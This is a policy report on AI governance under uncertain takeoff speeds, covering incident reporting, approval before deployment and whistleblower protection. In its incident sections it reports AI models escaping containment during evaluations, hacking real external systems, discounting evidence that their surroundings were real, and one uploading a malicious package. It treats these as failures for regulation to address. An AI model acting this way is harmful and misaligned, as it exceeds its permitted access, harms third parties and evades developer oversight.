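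Arnold and Llerena identify a deeper fault in the definition. A developer has to report only after establishing that a model was deceptive and that the risk of catastrophe has risen, although governments want reports partly to find out such things. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report anything unexpected that reveals advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or a failure of safety or security. The escape in late May would have qualified. Such a rule would also produce many reports of minor faults, which is tolerable if each report is short.

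EU law may also have had a gap. The Next Web points out that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the prototype that did most of the work, because OpenAI had not put it on the market. OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law would have deliberately created the same gap by limiting incident reports to deployed models.

In late August, OpenAI asked California to extend its law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This addresses the step that failed in July, but it is much more expensive than sending a report. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its own new safeguards. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the proposal could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors,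 but that the protections might be necessary anyway.

### The Claude incidents

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real systems outside the company during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

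SB 53 was in force but probably did not require these disclosures. Unless someone was hurt, only the deception category could apply, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. It judged the behaviour misaligned and reckless, but neither is enough to make an incident reportable. Anthropic therefore appears to have disclosed voluntarily, as OpenAI did.

The first of Anthropic's disclosures came nine days after OpenAI's announcement. To judge whether a company was prompt, an outsider needs to know when the event happened, when the company noticed it and when it told someone. The state reporting forms ask for only the first of these dates, along with why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Even a complete and accurate form therefore doesn't show whether the developer met the 15-day deadline, which runs from discovery. Adding the discovery date to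 the form would fix this with little extra work, and over time it would show how long companies take to notice incidents.

Voluntary disclosure is a poor measure of how common such incidents are. In July, KQED could find only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed a model escaping containment. Within weeks, according to Axios, Meta also reported that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing. Other companies may have failed to notice similar incidents or chosen not to disclose them. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not, so a purely voluntary system discourages disclosure.

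### What happens when progress speeds up

A compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. Suppose that a capability takes *C* operations to train today, and that the number required shrinks by a factor of *m* every year. Developers can then reach it without crossing a threshold *T* after

log(*C*/*T*) ÷ log(*m*) years.

If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ operations today and the amount needed falls threefold a year, it drops below the states' threshold of 10²⁶ after about 2.1 years. If automated research makes it fall ninefold a year, this takes just over one year. The EU's lower threshold would last twice as long in each case.

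The leading companies would probably continue to train models above the threshold, so the first models to fall below it would come from developers somewhat behind them. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that such models might one day need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year and recommend changes, but the legislature has to adopt them. SB 53 took about nine months from introduction to signature. If a breakthrough came just after one review, the next could be a year away, and changing the law could take most of another year.

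If AI improves slowly, the threshold has the opposite fault. As computing power gets cheaper, ordinary models will pass 10²⁶ operations, and small companies will have to publish reports about products that nobody considers dangerous. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements without new legislation, which should help whether AI improves quickly or slowly, but the compute threshold is set in the statute.

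The three-monthly summaries lose value even faster. If capability doubles every month, it grows eightfold between summaries. A model that a company first used the day after sending a summary could be obsolete before the state hears of it. A better rule for fast progress would require a company to send a brief notice whenever it starts using a model clearly more capable than its previous best. When progress is slow, this rule would produce fewer reports than a fixed schedule.

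The reports go to offices that may not be ready for them. California's go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and Illinois's go to its emergency management agency and its attorney general. These offices must review incident reports, but the laws set no deadline. New York will create a specialised office in its Department of Financial Services and charge large developers for the office's costs. Illinois will also charge large developers, but California's SB 53 has no such fee.

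The California and Illinois laws allow officials to send incident reports to the federal government, but do not mention sending it the summaries on internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) explicitly allows the state to share both. Arnold and Llerena single out the California and Illinois restriction as confusing, because the summaries are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and the federal government is best placed to use it. A state could receive an accurate warning that AI had begun to automate most of a company's research and have no clear way to send it to the federal government.

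Penalties are small as well. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue. New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations. Such fines may be enough when the duty to report is clear, since a report takes little work to write. But if a company's lawyers can plausibly argue that an incident falls outside the definition, the fines give the company little reason to report it anyway.

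### Why notice is still worth having

Most of these faults would be easy to fix, and a government can start collecting notices without a laboratory or a large staff. SB 53 was in force a year after its introduction. It already covers a superhuman AI researcher that arrives in 2027, and it would also be useful if one arrived in 2045. California will publish anonymised figures on incidents every year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Two decades of such records would help officials learn which kinds of incident lead to harm, so they could stop collecting reports on the rest. IFP recommends a federal incident-reporting law as one of its preparatory measures, which it chose partly because they have benefits even if automating AI research proves less dangerous than people fear.

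Companies can automate much of the work. Illinois will require them to provide summaries of their risk assessments for new models in a machine-readable format. A developer's systems could also notify the government whenever a large training run begins, a new model goes into internal use or a monitoring tool raises a serious alert. This would have saved only a day or two after OpenAI's tool raised its alert on July 19. But an automatic copy of the June alert would have reached someone with no stake in finishing the evaluation. However, most alerts are false alarms, and an office that receives hundreds a week will learn to ignore them.

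Arnold and Llerena would give companies more time for most reports so that they can concentrate on limiting the damage. For urgent cases, they suggest a simple notice first and the details later. This two-stage approach is safer for a government that does not know how fast AI will improve. The early notice takes only a few minutes, so little is lost if progress is slow, and the government at least knows whom to contact if progress is fast.

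A report achieves little if the official who receives it cannot act on it. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 do not authorise the offices that receive reports to stop a developer from using a model. Arnold and Llerena, who favour wider reporting, accept that "information is only as valuable as the actions it informs." If reports stay in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets few of the benefits.

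The events of July suggest that companies, as well as governments, can act on incidents. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems. OpenAI told the maker of the software its models had exploited, so that the maker could fix it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents soon afterwards, and OpenAI's announcement may have prompted them to look. The state laws, however, do not require a developer to tell the victim. OpenAI took about ten days from the intrusion to inform Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, and most of that time passed before OpenAI itself knew what had happened. A duty to warn victims and software makers would give reports some practical value even where officials cannot act.

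Reports can also lead legislators to create new powers, and it would be hard to write sensible ones without knowing what goes wrong inside AI companies. This is a good argument for reporting if takeoff is slow. If a legislature had begun work on a new law the day after OpenAI's announcement and moved as quickly as California did with SB 53, the law would take effect around July 2027. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher that year if nobody slows development. The law could still govern most of a takeoff that lasted several years, but if takeoff lasted only a few months, the reports would be useful only to people who already had the power to act on them.

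## Requiring approval before a system is used or released

Some schemes that look like approval rules give nobody outside the company the power to refuse approval. The designs differ in who decides, at what stage of a model's development or use, and what happens if the decision is late.

### Who decides

Approval by the developer's own staff is the quickest kind to set up. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. Internal reviewers already have access to the model and understand how it works, but their employer decides whether to wait for their review.

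The employer can also change the rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for deciding what to develop and deploy, went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when models change this fast, and some of the changes may have been minor. But outsiders can't put much trust in an approval requirement that the company itself revises about once a month.

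OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would have CAISI, the government's testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the centre has the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Khan considers this workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, which neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo.

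Anthropic (2026) published a rival framework eight days later. It sets out a range of enforcement options, including an agency that could act after any of four failures:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- An assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards.

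The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Developers would not need permission in advance.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's language on overriding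 state laws, and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing scheme, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. These two bills rely on independent organisations to test models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment.

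Congress could also be the approver. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), a proposal from the Institute for Law and AI, would give it this role for the executive branch's own use of AI. Congress would list sensitive functions, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic intelligence, and ban AI from them by default. To use a system for one of these functions, the president would have to send Congress a detailed plan, and Congress would have to pass an ordinary law permitting that deployment. Departments could still develop and test systems without approval. O'Keefe argues that soldiers and civil servants can resist unlawful orders, but a perfectly obedient AI system could one day do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

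| Design | Who can refuse | Stage | If the decision is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal reviews | The company | Internal use and release | The company decides |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody outside the company | Public release | The developer may release |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency | After one of four failures | The model stays in use, but rushing the evaluator is itself a failure |
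| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court | When the Commerce Department petitions | No block without a court order |
| MONITOR | The government | Release | Release waits, unless the law sets a deadline |
| FRONTIER | The government | When it finds a danger | The developer may go ahead |
| SAFE AI | The Commerce Secretary | Internal use and release | Depends on whether testing must finish first |
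| O'Keefe's proposal | Congress | Government use in listed functions | The ban remains |

### When the approver is late

Suppose that five frontier developers each release a model every six weeks, and that a team takes four weeks to review one. The government needs at least

developers × weeks per review ÷ weeks between releases

teams, which is 5 × 4 ÷ 6, or 3.3. If each developer releases a model every two weeks, it needs 10.

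With fewer teams, models arrive faster than the teams can review them, and the backlog grows without limit. Four teams finish one review a week. At the faster pace, 2.5 models arrive each week, so the backlog grows by 1.5 models a week and reaches 78 after a year. A model submitted then would wait about a year and a half for its review to begin.

Even at the slower pace, hiring only the minimum of four teams would cause long delays. If models arrive at random and reviews vary in length around an average of four weeks, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about four weeks before a review starts. A fifth team cuts the wait to less than a week.

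Two weeks between releases is not an extreme assumption. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted that it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Reviewing Google's models would have occupied 2.3 teams, and reviewing models from five developers at that pace would need more than 11 teams. Google's pace may not be typical, since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 five months later. Many releases are also small changes to an earlier model, and OpenAI's blueprint would set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. If only one release in three needed a full review, four teams could just about keep up with five developers releasing at Google's pace.

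Once reviews run late, the rule for missed deadlines matters more than the quality of the tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer may release its model without penalty if CAISI misses the deadline because it lacks staff, equipment or time. Suppose CAISI has four teams and a six-week deadline, and receives 2.5 models a week at regular intervals. If the teams take the models in order and finish every review they start, they meet the deadline for only the first four models. If they instead take the newest model each time and drop the others, they can review 40% of releases. Either way, most models reach the public without a finished review, even though the evaluation is mandatory by law.

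Khan observes that this default removes the remaining restraint on developers just when CAISI is overloaded. She suggests a time-limited extension instead. In the example, four extra weeks would raise the number of models reviewed on time from four to 12. An extension therefore helps with a temporary rush but not with a lasting increase in the pace of releases.

Under the opposite default, no model could be released without approval, so the shortage of reviewers would limit how often developers could release models. The four teams together can approve one model a week, so each of the five developers could release one every five weeks on average, however fast its research went. Developers would probably submit fewer models and make bigger changes in each. Releases would slow further if models became harder to test and reviews took longer, and they would stop if a funding lapse sent the reviewers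 home. There are serious arguments for slowing AI down on purpose, but a delay in hiring reviewers would be a strange basis for deciding how much to slow it.

When progress is slow, the two defaults hardly differ, because nearly every decision is made on time. A legislature could therefore adopt either one without noticing that, if progress is fast, one amounts to having no approval requirement and the other to a halt. A safer law would make the default depend on the model. If the deadline passed without a decision, a small update to an approved model could go ahead, while a model clearly more capable than any already approved would wait for a fixed period, which a named official could extend. Someone would still have to judge quickly which models count as small updates, and the developer knows most about that.

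Refusing by default suits O'Keefe's proposal better, because the delay affects only a few government functions and it would be hard to undo the damage if officials used AI to single out political opponents for prosecution. Even so, Congress might take months to approve a system whose underlying model was obsolete within weeks. O'Keefe would let each approval list the later changes it allows. If these included replacing the model, officials could end up using a system quite different from the one Congress examined.

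More money would help, though less than it might seem. Khan says an earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, but expects expert staff to be a tighter constraint than computing power. AI tools could also speed up reviews. If they cut a review from four weeks to one, three teams could handle a release from each developer every two weeks. But reviewers would have to check the tools, and the tools would have to keep improving as fast as the models.

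### Models that stay inside the company

Approval at release doesn't cover models that a company keeps for itself. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face in July, so nobody would have submitted it for a release review. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists other dangers that can arise before release: someone could steal a model that only staff use, the developer could misuse it, or it could escape human control before training ends. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) already defined catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model.

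The gap between a company's internal and public models widens with takeoff speed. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it. If time horizons double every four months, its best internal model can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as its best public one can. If they double every month, it can handle tasks 64 times as long.

A fast takeoff also gives companies more reason to withhold their best models, because a model that speeds up research may be worth more to the company used internally than sold. A strict release rule strengthens this incentive, since the company can keep using the model while it waits for approval. AI development would appear to the public to slow down even though the research that worried legislators continued as before.

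The two companies' proposals would make internal models more visible without requiring permission to use them. OpenAI's blueprint calls for periodic independent assessments covering highly capable internal deployments. Anthropic wants developers to publish risk reports at least every six months and to include any internal models substantially riskier than the public ones. Reports every six months would miss even more than the states' quarterly summaries do. Anthropic accepts that reports may have to become more frequent if progress accelerates.

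In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders in September for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The SAFE AI Act would provide this, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, testing would begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development.

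The Commerce Secretary would get the power to order emergency halts almost immediately, but for a year and a half the government might have no evaluators of its own to determine which models to halt. State laws would still apply during that time, because none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would have overridden them.

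### Approving something other than a release

Requiring approval for internal use is complicated because a training run produces many intermediate versions of a model, and staff may try several in a week. If each of the five developers put one new version into internal use every week, four-week reviews would require 20 teams. A narrower rule could require approval only when a company gives a model more freedom, for example by letting it run experiments unsupervised.

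Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar for a hypothetical US government AGI project. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve the training of new models and any expansion of their permissions. Staff would have to present a safety case before moving to each new stage. The design depends on the government running the project, because a regulator supervising five private companies would find out less and find it out later.

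She also describes how often companies' own frameworks called for new tests in 2025. OpenAI's called for them at every doubling of *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Tests tied to effective compute come sooner when AI progress speeds up, but reviewers then have more work. If effective compute grows tenfold in a year, OpenAI's interval produces about three rounds of tests, and if it grows a hundredfold, between six and seven.

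Permanent inspectors would deal with some of these problems. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas, and the SAFE AI Act would use government staff for this. Inspectors can start work during training, so less remains to be done when the model is finished. They can also see internal models without waiting for a submission, and do not have to relearn a company's systems for each review.

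Inspectors who spend years in one company may come to share its managers' views. The problem starts with recruitment, because few people outside the leading companies have the necessary expertise. Khan therefore wants recusal rules and cooling-off periods for staff who move between companies and the government. A small team of inspectors would also struggle to follow research done mostly by AI systems, which could run thousands of experiments overnight.

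The government could also approve the company instead of its models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that regulation should cover large developers as a whole, as it often does in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. The paper gives an example of how poorly rules tied to models can keep up with new technology. The Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly not have been covered by the bill.

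Automated research makes such escapes from regulation more likely. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company using a regulated model to discover a better design, then training a new model of that design with too little computing power for the law to cover it. Lawyers could argue for years about whether the new model should be covered, a dispute that regulating the company instead of the model would avoid.

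Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the content of the rules open and do not propose licensing companies, but a government could base a licence on their idea. The government might inspect each company's security, testing and internal controls once a year. If each inspection took one team 12 weeks, inspecting five companies would take 60 team-weeks a year, slightly more than one team could do. The workload would be the same whether each company released five models or 50.

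Under a yearly licence, officials may know nothing about the models a company is using 11 months after its inspection. Inspectors could check the licence conditions between yearly inspections, and the government could reserve full reviews for models with a large jump in capability. Of the arrangements considered here, this combination copes best with uncertainty about the pace of AI progress. It avoids hundreds of reviews of minor updates if progress is slow, and a government inspector is already on site if progress is fast. Hiring inspectors still takes time, and the only part that could start immediately is an emergency power to halt a model.

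### If dangerous AI is decades away

Requiring approval is hardest to justify if the feared capabilities are a long way off. If five developers each released a model every six weeks, they would submit about 870 models in 20 years. Suppose two of those were dangerous and the tests wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Officials would hold up about 43 harmless models to catch at most two dangerous ones, and they might stop taking the flags seriously after the first few false alarms.

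Delaying harmless products does real harm, especially when they would save lives, but the delay need not accumulate. If developers work on the next model while officials review the last one, the public stays four weeks behind instead of falling further behind each year. The direct cost is also small by the industry's standards. If five developers shared the $100 million a year that Khan mentions, each would pay $20 million. By comparison, Anthropic's framework would cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, or earn more than $500 million from AI.

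A government that expects long timelines could instead prepare to shut models down after release. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This would burden developers little while nothing goes wrong, and it would also help in a fast takeoff if somebody noticed the danger in time. It would not work for models whose weights the developer has published, because other people can run copies on their own computers. The case for approval before release is strongest for those models, whether timelines are short or long.

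Requiring approval can also protect large companies from competition. Khan compares the proposed evaluations and audits to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act, quoted in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, reply that the bill spares smaller companies because it covers only those that spend heavily on AI. The July version required audits only of companies that could afford them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a developer needed an annual independent audit only if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years.

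That reply weakens as training gets cheaper and developers below the threshold catch up. Congress would then have to either lower the threshold and burden smaller companies, or keep it and leave some dangerous systems uncovered.

Large companies could also influence the tests themselves. Khan warns that whoever decides how to measure AI's progress in improving itself also decides what counts as dangerous. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop such measures with the developers and rely partly on the developers' own figures. In Anthropic's October draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's June framework had suggested addressing this by having the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Khan wants Congress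 to consider using government staff as well, since the companies they assess would not be paying them.

The most serious objection is that a government could use approval to punish its critics or favour its friends. American AI companies have reason to worry about this. The Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in March 2026. Hashim thinks the company behind the October draft was trying to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. On a 20-year timeline, several presidents would control the approval power, and most people would distrust at least one of them.

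Anthropic's June framework offers several protections against this. The agency could act only on the listed failures, not on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in expedited court review. These protections make sense on a long timeline, when a few months of argument do little harm. On a short timeline, requiring the agency to win in court before it acts could leave a dangerous model in use for most of a takeoff.

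One of Anthropic's options would let the agency act quickly while keeping it subject to the courts. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could restrict a model immediately, but the order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A president could then stop a rival's model for a few weeks, but not longer without a judge's agreement. Congress would have to choose the period carefully, because the model would go back into use if the court didn't rule in time.

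## Protecting insiders who report problems

An employee can warn the government about a model that no notification or approval rule covers. For example, the OpenAI team that saw models reaching the internet in late May 2026 could have phoned an official weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Whistleblower laws try to protect employees who give such warnings by barring employers from punishing them.

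Without that protection, employees who speak up can lose a lot of money. When Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million of shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and the dangers these employees feared were not yet illegal.

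### What an employee may disclose

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, an employee who reasonably believes that the developer has broken SB 53 may disclose information about it. The employee may also disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk, which has the same high threshold as in the law's incident-reporting rules. The employee may make these disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers and colleagues with power to investigate, but the law does not list journalists as permitted recipients.

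The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties must rely on the state's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, including violations of SB 53.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticized the law but welcomed the channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights.

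If a developer punishes an employee who reported a problem, the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. This burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

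A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It covers current and former employees and contractors, whatever their duties, and would let them go to a regulator, the police or any member of Congress. They could report a breach of federal law, security weak enough for someone to steal a state-of-the-art system, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and her co-authors point out that federal law has used this standard for decades and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. But the bill is slightly more demanding, because the employee must also reasonably believe that somebody has failed to deal with the danger.

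The bill has not become law. Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, lists no action after the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists the amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", which leaves it available for a vote without scheduling one. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will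 have to start again. A separate bipartisan bill on whistleblowers at federal contractors also stalled when Congress postponed it on 30 November (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*).

The EU relies on its general whistleblower directive of 2019, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants. They may report directly to the authorities and, in some cases, such as when danger is imminent, to the press. The European AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, about eight months before the protection began. A report has to concern a breach of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may be a breach. It is less clear how much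 the directive would help someone employed in California.

| Route | Who is protected | What they may report | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety staff of frontier developers | Catastrophic danger, breach of SB 53 | Monthly updates from large developers, none for the state |
| Federal bill | Employees and contractors, past and present | Unanswered danger, breach of federal law, weak security | None for acting on the report |
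| EU directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, applicants | Breach of the AI Act | National authorities acknowledge within 7 days and normally reply within 3 months |
| US intelligence complaint | Intelligence staff and contractors | Serious problem in an intelligence activity | 14 days for the inspector general, none for directions on reaching Congress |

### Classified work

SB 53 offers less protection on government projects. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The federal bill would protect only lawful disclosures, so it would not protect someone who described a classified project to a person without clearance. If the government moved frontier AI research into secret facilities, more of the people who knew about a danger would have to report it through the procedures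 for classified complaints.

An intelligence agency employee takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general of the intelligence agencies, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still go to the intelligence committees of Congress, but must first get directions from the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) on how to do so securely.

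A letter of 11 February 2026 from Whistleblower Aid (2026), a non-profit that represents whistleblowers, describes how this worked in one case. An intelligence employee alleged that officials had restricted an intelligence report for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime for the same reason. The employee completed the complaint on 21 May 2025. The inspector general's office finished its review 14 days later, on 4 June. It found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not determine whether they were credible. On 6 June the employee asked for directions on contacting Congress. The office forwarded the request to the DNI's lawyers that day and asked about it at least monthly. The employee was still waiting for directions on 11 February, 250 days after the request.

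The letter also quotes the government's side. The DNI's office denied breaking the law, which sets no deadline for giving directions. It blamed the employee for putting highly classified intelligence on the intake form, which the employee disputes. The inspector general called the underlying report the most sensitive the office had ever received in such a complaint, and had hand-delivered the complaint to the "Gang of Eight", a small group of congressional leaders, who had to return it after reading it. The DNI's office considered this sufficient, but the employee's lawyers wanted a meeting with the committees.

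The complaint may have been weak, but that does not explain the missing directions. On 9 June 2025, after seeing new evidence, the acting inspector general found that one of the two allegations did not appear credible and still could not assess the other. But the inspector general's office confirmed that this finding did not affect the employee's right to go to the committees.

In this case the step with a 14-day deadline took 14 days, while the step without a deadline was still unfinished after eight months. Over those 250 days, a capability that doubles every four months would grow about fourfold, and one that doubles every month about 300-fold. Congress could set a short deadline for the directions and let employees use a standard secure route if none arrive. The committees would also need staff who understand AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*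 reported in 2018 that some observers thought the committees had too little expertise and authority.

### From a suspicion to an action

Suppose an OpenAI employee had seen the models reach the internet and reported it on 31 May 2026 through the kind of internal channel SB 53 requires. The company would have had to give the employee a first update around the end of June. But it has to share such reports with its officers and directors only once a quarter, so the people with the most power to halt the evaluation might not have heard about the report before the main attack began on 8 July.

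The employee could have phoned the attorney general instead. It is doubtful whether SB 53 would have protected that call, because the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the escape created a danger of catastrophe. The federal bill would have suited the case better, since the evaluation continued after the warning. Either way, the attorney general's staff would have had to find someone who could judge whether the report was serious. The state may forward an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 sets no deadline for assessing or forwarding the report and gives nobody the power to stop the evaluation.

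Even so, a call from the attorney general's office might have worked, because managers who ignore a junior colleague may be more careful once they know a law enforcement official is asking questions. But it would be unwise to depend on such persuasion if the company thought it was weeks from beating its rivals to a superhuman AI researcher.

### How many people know

Whistleblowing also depends on somebody choosing to speak. If *n* people know about a problem and each would report it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is

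1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 2%, which is only a guess, the chance that somebody reports is 98% with 200 informed people, 33% with 20, and about 10% with five. For a group of 20 to reach 98%, protections would have to raise each person's probability of reporting from 2% to about 18%.

AI research automation reduces *n*, the number of potential witnesses, because a company needs fewer people to run experiments and read the results. Secrecy also reduces it, because a company that fears theft has good reason to restrict what staff can see. SB 53's special protections cover only staff with safety duties. If 200 people know about a danger and only 20 of them have those duties, the protections apply to just those 20.

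A fast takeoff also leaves people less time to come forward. Suppose the 2% is each person's chance of reporting within a year, and they are equally likely to report at any time. If the problem matters for only one month, each person's chance of reporting in time is much lower.

| People who know | Report within a year | Report within a month |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 29% |
| 20 | 33% | 3% |
| 5 | 10% | 1% |

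An official who receives a single anonymous accusation may want a second witness before confronting a powerful company. Over the full year, the chance of at least two reports is 91% with 200 people but only 6% with 20.

All these figures assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful. Colleagues see the same evidence, fear the same managers and own shares in the same company. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company is so hostile that nobody would report, and that otherwise each person has a 4% chance of reporting. The average is still 2%, but the chance of a report from 200 people falls from 98% to 50%, and hiring more people cannot raise it above 50%. In a large group, each witness may also assume that somebody else has already reported the problem.

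People can also encourage one another. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about pacing AI research, and signing such a letter is easier when hundreds of colleagues already have. But signing a public letter is much less risky than giving officials confidential evidence against an employer, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to *p*.

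California's SB 53 requires judges to consider the "chilling effect" on colleagues when deciding whether to grant an employee temporary relief. A quick order reinstating one employee could raise *p* more than a large award several years later.

### Slow courts and simple rules

A warning can reach an official within minutes, but protecting the person who gave it takes longer. Under the federal bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department had made no final decision after 180 days. That wait is about half the length of a one-year takeoff, and a trial would add more time. Employees who won would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, plus compensation.

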